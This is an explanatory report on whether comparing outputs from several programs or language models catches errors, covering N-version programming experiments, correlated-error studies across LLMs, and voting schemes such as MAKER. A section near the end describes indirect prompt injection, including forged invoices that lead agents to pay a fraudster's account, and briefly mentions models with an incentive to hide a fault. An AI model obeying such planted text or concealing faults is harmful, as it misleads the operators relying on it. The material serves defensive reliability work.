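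Using a pair of reliable programs instead of one cut the rate of undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. If each program failed on one input in 10,000 and the failures were independent, the factor would be 10,000. Unreliable programs did fail almost independently, but as programs became more reliable, their remaining faults became more correlated, much as Knight and Leveson had suspected. A 100-fold reduction would still be very useful to a company paying invoices.

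Run-time checks helped much less, and their benefit varied widely. Van der Meulen says it is fairly random whether a check matches the faults programmers actually make. The invoice agent's limits have the same weakness, since they let the €780 error through.

Two publications from this project differ on when run-time checks are most useful. *On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005) found that the checks helped unreliable programs most and reliable ones relatively little. The 2008 thesis, which also includes a later study of such checks, concludes that they were equally effective for both. Either way, a second program gave reliable programs a larger improvement than the checks did, but at a higher cost.

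The contest programs also show that programs with a shared oversight can still disagree. For one problem, contestants had to write a program that takes two numbers, $i$ and $j$, and computes a result from the range between them. Many forgot that $i$ could be larger than $j$. In one analysis, about 26% of the programs had this fault and returned 0 in such cases. Others had much the same fault but returned 1. Comparing a 0 with a 1 would raise an alarm even though both are wrong.

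Writing the two programs in different languages added little to the benefit of having a second program. Van der Meulen found that Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in a common kind of loop that C and C++ programmers often got wrong. Otherwise, people using different languages tended to make the same types of mistake.

Most of these programs were a few dozen to a few hundred lines long, and most of the contestants were young enthusiasts. Some submitted the same solution under two names, but van der Meulen found that these copies were usually correct and so had little effect on the results. To get enough faults to study, he used each contestant's first submission that wasn't completely wrong, so the programs had been debugged less than software in ordinary use.

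### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical industries because writing several versions of a program was expensive, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Language models can write extra versions cheaply, so researchers can now repeat the old experiments with models in place of programmers.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they made 69 attempts, one for each combination of agent, model and language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Of the other 21, 12 produced no usable file, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that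 gave a wrong result in the tests. They then ran the 48 accepted programs on one million random inputs and counted failures as in the 1986 experiment.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
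| Average failures of a three-program majority | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually better than the students', and their coincident failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with 10 times for the students. But voting helped the agents' programs much less. It cut their average number of failures to about a third, while it cut the students' to about an eighteenth.

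The reason is that a coincident failure counts once whether two programs fail or 20. The students' coincident failures usually involved two to four programs. The agents' failures were much more concentrated, and the published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. That pattern alone would make 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three fail, and the actual number was 5,452. If this reading is right, comparing one of the 18 with a randomly chosen other program would miss the shared failures 36% of the time.

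Voting was therefore close to all or nothing. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest averaged 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. Most of the fall in the average from 387 to 131 came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures.

Most of the shared failures came from a mistake about circles. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

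The result is a yes or no, so every program with this mistake gives the same wrong answer when the mistake changes the result. The 200 acceptance tests were also unlikely to catch it, because a fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in that many random tests.

Changing the programming language didn't prevent shared failures. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. Across all languages, 21 programs failed on at least one input. Of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from different agents. None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed, so choosing a better agent would have helped more in this experiment than voting among several.

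A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity that rounding exposed. For two conditions involving angles, the specification leaves open whether to measure the angle between two lines from the inside or the outside. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the supplied comparison function treats nearly equal numbers as equal, with a tolerance that depends on their size. An inside angle just below 180 degrees and the matching outside angle just above it can therefore give different results. Some Gemini programs used the outside angle, while the reference program used the inside one. The experiment counted these cases as failures, although the specification allows both readings.

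Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis doesn't really support this, because the circle mistake was by far the most common and was a wrong calculation. A clearer instruction from the operator would fix the angle problem, but a model that uses the wrong method for circles may need a worked example or a separate test.

The researchers used one task and made one attempt for each combination, so another run could produce different faults. The models may also have learned from much of the same text, including discussions of this specification, which has been public for decades.

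### More tasks and mixed groups

A broader study from July 2026 suggests that the result extends beyond the anti-missile task. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three ways of prompting. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

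On average, majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. For example, if votes among independent programs would have cut the failure rate from 10% to 3%, the actual votes would have cut it only to about 7%. With five programs, the share was 44%, almost the same as with three. When all the programs came from the same model, it was below 30%. The researchers also read the code and found that even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying mistake.

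Another study from the same month compared model-written programs with older ones written by people, using three specifications. It measured the reliability of pairs of programs rather than majority votes. Combining programs improved reliability, especially when they came from different sources, but the improvement depended partly on the programming language and the settings used to generate the programs. The researchers also paired model-written programs with human-written ones. An operator who already has a conventional program for reading a supplier's invoices could similarly compare its results with the agent's.

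### From fixed programs to an agent's steps

Running a program again on the same invoice can't catch a mistake, because the program doesn't change. But a language model writes a new answer each time, so a second run of the same model could catch random mistakes, which the program experiments don't measure.

Because the set of programs is fixed, the samples are also smaller than they look. The 27 student programs failed nearly 19,000 times, but all the failures came from 45 faults. Running a million inputs measures the effects of those faults very precisely but gives little information about which faults another 27 programmers would introduce. The 2026 repeat depends even more heavily on the circle mistake. Testing an invoice agent on thousands of invoices with the same layout would have a similar weakness, so an operator should test many layouts and suppliers.

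The inputs to the anti-missile programs came from a random generator whose designers knew every parameter in advance. Nobody can list all the inputs an agent might receive, such as a document in an unfamiliar format or a web page that changed overnight. An agent's results can also take many more forms than yes or no, which changes how often a comparison check misses errors and raises false alarms.

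Finally, all versions in these experiments received the same input every time, unlike two agents working separately on a whole task. If one agent asks the supplier for a corrected invoice in the second step and the other goes ahead with the original, they have different information in the third step. From then on, a difference between their results may reflect only that earlier choice.

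## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

Researchers measure how often language models make the same mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors. The results can look contradictory, partly because the studies count different things.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Each model is wrong on 200, both are wrong on 100, and on 60 of those 100 they give the same wrong answer.

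| What a study might count | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong | 60 of 300 | 20% |
| Error correlation | | 0.375 |
| One model's errors that a comparison check misses | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Wrong answers among those the models agree on | 60 of 760 | 8% |

The same pair of models can therefore seem very similar or fairly independent, depending on the measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the measure in the second row. That measure includes questions that only one model gets wrong, because on those the other model's answer exposes the error. The measures in the last two rows matter most to an operator, but few studies report them directly.

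### Shared wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used stored answers from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and HuggingFace's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

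When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have matched a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between those two models.

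More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. On Helm, their statistical model predicts that two models' errors will match about 13 percentage points more often if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and only 2 points more often if they come from the same company. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the increase was about 5 points for accuracy, 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared architecture.

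Better models can let fewer errors through even when their errors are more strongly correlated. Suppose two models judge whether invoices match their orders, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their error correlation is 0.4. Both are then wrong on 10.4% of invoices. If two better models are each wrong only 5% of the time but have an error correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1% of invoices, even though comparing their answers exposes 38% of each model's errors instead of 48%.

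The comparison with chance probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order and without the text the questions were based on. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Its choices were still very uneven when Bradley removed the question and left only the options.

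Some apparent shared errors come from mistakes in the test. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But on the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, the models usually chose several different options.

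In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, without internet access, 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

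A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 75% for the average model. If 15 models with that average accuracy made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right on about 98%.

The models were much more useful for detecting errors than for choosing answers by majority vote. On all but five questions, at least one model was right, so flagging every disagreement would have caught at least 43 of the roughly 48 wrong majority answers. It would also have flagged about two thirds of all questions.

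Manrique and colleagues examined why nearly every model got some questions wrong. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a resolution that the models had not been given. Others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, but models tended to choose a more specific option. One contained an error, an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Similarly, if the second page of an invoice is missing, an invoice agent and the model checking it might both miss the shipping charge, even if they come from different developers.

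### How often agreed answers are wrong

Kohli measured how often nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the same mistake. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 people chose most often. Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 questions.

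| Task | Effective number of votes | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, another set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best model did about as well as the panel in the main test and better in the others. An operator would need questions with known answers to identify the best model. More complicated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Asking the models to reason step by step increased their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 in the main test and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

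All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs in the main set and were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that independent models would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers, so agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where the models disagreed.

If the panel were used as a comparison check, an alarm on any disagreement would catch 90% of the majority's errors, since the models disagreed on about 251 of the roughly 280 pairs the majority got wrong. It would also flag about 430 of the 720 correct majority answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but the check would still flag 22 of these because the models gave different wrong answers.

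The human majority's answer isn't always the only reasonable one, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect a different reading of the sentences. Different readings can't explain all of them, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined whether agreement between answers, mainly repeated answers from one model, is a sign that they are correct. Fifty-three graduate students collected 265,000 answers from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Questions with more agreement tended to have more correct answers, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that ranking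 the questions by agreement gave the same order as ranking them by correctness.

The full-size GPT-4.1 repeated its answers most often but was no more accurate than the smaller "mini" version. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases, and in nearly half of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Running such a model again and comparing the answers would miss many of its errors. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and current models are more accurate, but Ding found a similar pattern in the newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its answers more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly less accurate.

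Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The chance rate in this table accounts for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The difference for Opus was not statistically significant, and all these counts are small. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on at most 29 of the 46 questions (63%), so at least a fifth of the answers each pair agreed on were wrong. Both developers' models usually made these shared errors consistently, so asking each model several times would not have revealed most of them.

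### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured how often a whole group of models fails together, using 67 models from 21 providers, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a mathematics test with open answers. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because there were so few cases. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of problems.

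Any two models from this group both get at least those 17 problems wrong, so choosing a different pair can't help with them. Chen counted joint failures whether or not the wrong answers matched, so the share that a comparison of answers would miss is unknown. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

Question format made a large difference. When 52 models were tested on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then removed the options and asked for free answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions fully graded in this form (12.7%, interval 6.2% to 22.0%). For the models and questions in both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

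Guessing explains part of this. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million, but free answers rarely allow a lucky guess. Five language models graded the free answers, and Kohli's results are a reason to treat those grades with caution, because the graders may share mistakes too. However, Chen also found joint failures on tasks that didn't rely on such graders. In a programming test, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 hard problems.

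### Mixing model families

Several of these studies compared pairs of models within a family with pairs from different families.

| Study and test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
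| Gorbett and colleagues, another method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation in every case, but by no more than about 0.11. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families left 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than seven models with the panel's average correlation would provide.

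Gorbett and colleagues also measured how this affects false agreement, the share of false statements that both models accept. They used 15 open-weight models from five families and statements from five datasets. To compare families, they used probes rather than the models' written answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. A probe's errors may differ from those in the model's written answers, so the results apply only indirectly to a check that compares outputs.

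With one kind of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the other, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, a difference small enough to be chance. The cross-family rate was higher with the second kind partly because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. When the researchers left them out, the cross-family rate stayed at 8.9% with the first kind of probe but fell to 8.4% with the second, the same as within families.

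Lower correlation made so little difference because about half of the false agreement would have occurred even if the models' errors were independent, since both models were often wrong. The false agreement rate of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing the right pair mattered much more than mixing model families.

Gorbett and colleagues call the benefit of mixing model families "largely illusory", which may be too strong for models that make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no steps. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the share of the first model's errors that the second exposes from 58% to 67%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate would raise that share to 71%. An operator should therefore prefer a second model from a different family if the options are about equally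 accurate, but not give up much accuracy for it.

### Finding shared errors with opposite claims

All these measurements require known correct answers, which an operator usually doesn't have for live work. The check with complementary claims, introduced earlier, avoids this problem by asking each model about pairs of opposite statements. If two models each accept both statements in a pair, they must share an error.

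The check can't find errors that are consistent with each other. If both models drop the comma from the German invoice, they will accept "The total is more than €10,000" and reject "The total is €10,000 or less". Both answers are wrong, but the check can't distinguish them from correct readings of a large invoice. Gorbett and colleagues proved that without some assumption about which statements are true, more unlabelled answers can't raise the minimum.

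How much false agreement the check finds depends on how often models contradict themselves. On the models' yes-or-no outputs, it initially proved 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset, but much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to almost anything. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. The check missed the rest, so a low result is not evidence that the models are reliable.

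The corrected outputs also show that relying on agreement can be risky. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. Without labels, the check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

The statements in each pair also have to contradict each other. "The invoice includes a machine part" and "The invoice includes shipping" are both true of the German invoice, so two models that correctly accept both would seem to share an error. The researchers could build their pairs from existing datasets, but an operator would have to write them for each kind of step.

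Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Using activity from both models worked no better than using activity from the better model alone. This is another reason for an operator to look for a more accurate second model before a more unusual one.

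### When a different model helps

Some studies find a clear benefit from using different models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. This held after the analysis accounted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

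This is consistent with the small effect of mixing families because the studies make different comparisons. *Verification Mirage* compares a model with itself, while the family studies compare one pair of different models with another pair. Most of the benefit seems to come from using another model at all. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. Chen found a similar drop on a hard multiple-choice test, from 0.80 between repeated answers by the best model to 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy.

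Differences in the models' accuracy explain another part of the apparent conflict. Chen had all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models vote. On the harder test, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models often outvoted it. When Chen used only the six models of similar accuracy, voting among different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than voting among three answers from the best model. On a mathematics test, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. The Colombian panel combined models with accuracies from 58% to 91%, so its result is weak evidence about groups of equally good models.

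It also matters whether the goal is to choose an answer or to notice an error. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, found that ten models together could solve up to 83% more programming problems than the best one alone. But choosing the solutions most similar to the others favoured common mistakes and discarded useful differences between the models. A comparison check treats those differences as signs of a possible error.

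An operator can compare candidate models by running them on the kinds of steps the agent performs, using cases with known answers, and counting how many of the agent's errors each model exposes and how many false alarms it causes. Looking up one correlation isn't enough to choose between them.

### From test questions to an agent's steps

Most of these studies used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, which can make a comparison check look worse or better than it would be on an agent's steps. When a question has only three wrong options, two models that are both wrong will often pick the same one by chance. This is less likely when they have to write an amount. But Chen's test with GPQA questions suggests that models fail together more often when they have to produce the answer themselves.

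Models can also agree on a letter in a multiple-choice test for reasons unrelated to the question. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 model kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that a preference for certain letters was the largest pattern in their errors apart from overall skill. That pattern depended mostly on one very small model, so the problem may be minor for the models an operator would choose. It doesn't apply when an agent extracts an amount, because the task has no answer letters.

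Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. The best model got 90.5% of the Colombian multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on the questions that required written answers. The hardest written questions asked for exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent law applied. An agent with a search tool could look these up, so tests without tools may overstate how often agents make mistakes because they lack knowledge. Such tests also don't measure mistakes in choosing a search or reading its results.

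The estimation study more closely resembles a numerical step in an agent's work because its models had to produce numbers. The models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same question, so two estimates that are both too high can fall within a comparison check's tolerance and pass. The correlation between different models' errors ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 across four datasets, and flawed answer keys explained little of it. But the models were small, and they were guessing at unknown quantities, which should produce different errors from reading a printed total.

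Errors that depend on the setting may be especially hard to find. In Song's experiment with planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors, and a fresh session of the model that wrote the material found 48%. No reviewer found more than 31% of the errors that could be recognised only from the operational context. For example, a second model can't take into account that a supplier changed banks last week unless that information is in its input.

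Test questions are also separate from one another, so they don't measure whether two models would make the same mistake after 20 steps, each reading its own tool results, or whether a shared mistake would affect later work. A 5% rate of joint failure on mathematics problems therefore can't simply be applied to each step of an agent's run.

When models agree about an unusual case, their agreement may reflect a shared weakness. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or new situations as a possible warning sign. An operator can't investigate every agreement, but could have a person check a sample, especially when the supplier or invoice layout is new.

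### Text written to mislead models

Agents also read web pages, emails and documents that other people may have written to mislead them. This is a serious problem for a comparison check because such text usually leads every model to the same wrong action. If both models take a fraudster's bank account number from a forged invoice, their results match and the check misses the error.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested 2,679 texts that had each misled at least one model in a public competition. Texts that worked on vulnerable models mostly worked on other vulnerable models. But the 44 texts that had misled Claude Opus 4.5, a robust model, misled each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. These figures come from texts already known to work, so they don't measure how often an ordinary agent would be misled.

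*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier competition and finds that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. Using models from different families can help a lot against attack text made for one particular model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), attack text tuned to a small Qwen model still worked about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models. It worked less than 2% of the time on two GPT-5 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

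A second model from a different family helps more when the text exploits a quirk of one model than when it exploits a weakness that many models share. For payments, checking the account number against a record that the incoming document can't change is safer than relying on two models that read the same document. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that the work is correct if both have an incentive to hide a fault.

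## Experiments that compare parallel answers during an agent's work

Since late 2025, several research groups have moved from separate test questions to longer tasks, in which models answer the same step or carry out the same task in parallel.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these tests, which used the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

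Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to the same small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each prompt contains a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which goes into the next prompt. Prompts don't include the reasoning from earlier calls, so confused reasoning in one call can affect later calls only through a wrong move or position.

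A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. MAKER therefore samples several answers to each step and accepts one only when it has $k$ more votes than any other. If $k$ is 3 and the first three answers match, MAKER accepts that answer. If they split two to one, the leading answer needs at least two more votes.

Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

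$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

This follows from pairing each series of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead with the same series with every vote reversed, which ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first series has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

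If errors on different steps are independent, the chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the smallest $k$ that gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect run on the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy of one answer | Smallest $k$ | Average answers per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
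| 90% | 8 | 10.0 | 97.6% |

At 99.9% accuracy per step, a $k$ of 2 would give only a 35% chance of finishing the task without an error. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong winner about 999 times less likely, so a task a thousand times as long only needs $k$ to be about one higher. In general, $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

With $k = 3$, MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. The first three votes settled nearly every step, so later votes added almost nothing to the cost.

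The voting works because each call makes only one move. Two long answers rarely match in every detail, even when the model is accurate. By the paper's formulas, a model with 99% accuracy per move would cost more than 10,000 times as much to run with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

### Discarding long and badly formatted answers

MAKER also has a range check. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format, and samples another one. To measure the effect of the length limit, Meyerson and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of voting. The error rate was about 1 in 1,000 for shorter answers, but rose to about 1 in 10 for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

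In one of the long answers, for example, the model counted disk 2 as free to move, overlooking that it lay under disk 1. It then found three legal moves, although the instructions said there would be one. It went over the same positions repeatedly and reached the token limit before finishing its answer.

Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate. It mainly helped on steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced only one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting, and discarding those answers eliminated some of these steps. This is a reason not to automatically repair a badly formatted answer from an invoice agent, because the bad format may be a sign that the amount is wrong too.

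Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. In both wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read that peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto the peg. The two answers added disk 13 at opposite ends of the list. MAKER counted them as different answers because it compares the new position as well as the move. If it had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted together and it would have been harder for the right answer to win.

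### When more votes make things worse

As with a majority vote, extra votes reduce accuracy on a step where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model reads the total on an invoice layout correctly 40% of the time and drops the decimal comma the other 60%, the right amount wins the vote 23% of the time with a $k$ of 3 and less than 2% of the time with a $k$ of 10.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that, in general, as one model casts more votes, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. On the Hanoi puzzle, that share was apparently 100%. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps before the main experiment, no step had an error in both runs.

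Repeated answers are much less useful on other tasks. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) had models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions and programs. When one model judged the same item several times, the median correlation between its underlying judgements was 1.00, and the majority vote of three answers was hardly better than a single answer.

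MAKER's task was also unusually well suited to voting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance, each step had exactly one right answer, and the prompt described the whole situation, so the model didn't depend on web pages or databases that might be wrong. In a smaller experiment, the model also had to decide how to divide up the work. With enough votes, that system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and 95% of the six-digit pairs, but these problems also have only one right answer.

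Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples when errors repeat. Work on computer-use agents suggests this could help. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that cropping a screenshot by a few pixels can turn a model's correct click into a wrong one, or the reverse. They collect predictions from several views of the screen and choose the centre of the densest cluster. Averaging all the predictions can fail, as in *Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026), where the average of eight predicted clicks often landed on empty background between icons. For a comparison check, it is probably better to compare which button each click would press than the coordinates.

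### Voting on a web agent's actions

An agent working in a browser often has several reasonable next actions. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, propose up to 20 actions at each step. Another call to a language model grouped proposals that meant the same thing, and the agent carried out the most popular action.

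| Proposals per step | Tasks solved, WebArena-Lite | Tasks solved, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped a little on WebArena-Lite but made results worse on Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks on real websites. Generating 20 proposals also used about 20 times as many tokens as generating one. Lee and colleagues think votes for similar actions were probably still split because the actions were worded differently. The Online-Mind2Web results come from a single run, and a language model judged success.

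Lee and colleagues then had the same model read the proposals and choose one in an extra call. With five proposals per step, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the extra call sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all the proposals agreed on. Votes were more evenly split in runs that failed, especially in later steps, so they made the extra call only when the votes were divided. This did up to 11.8% better than letting the majority pick the action, and it used fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step.

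*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by repeating whole runs. Four agents, each based on a different model, answered 200 questions ten times by searching and reading documents. A majority vote among three runs of the same agent was at most 2 percentage points more accurate than one run. Accepting an answer only if all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the four models, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

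Mehta's figures also give approximate detection and false alarm rates for a check that flags any disagreement among three runs.

| Model | Wrong majority answers flagged | Right majority answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 34% |

The check was nearly useless for Gemini 3 Pro, whose answers agreed across runs almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The consistency of its actions was more informative. On questions where its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 41.2% where they used four or more. The number of different sequences partly reflects how hard a question is, but for Gemini the link with accuracy remained after Mehta accounted for difficulty. The scoring program also marked some correct answers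 wrong, such as a name written with "and" instead of "&".

### Four agents that compare facts

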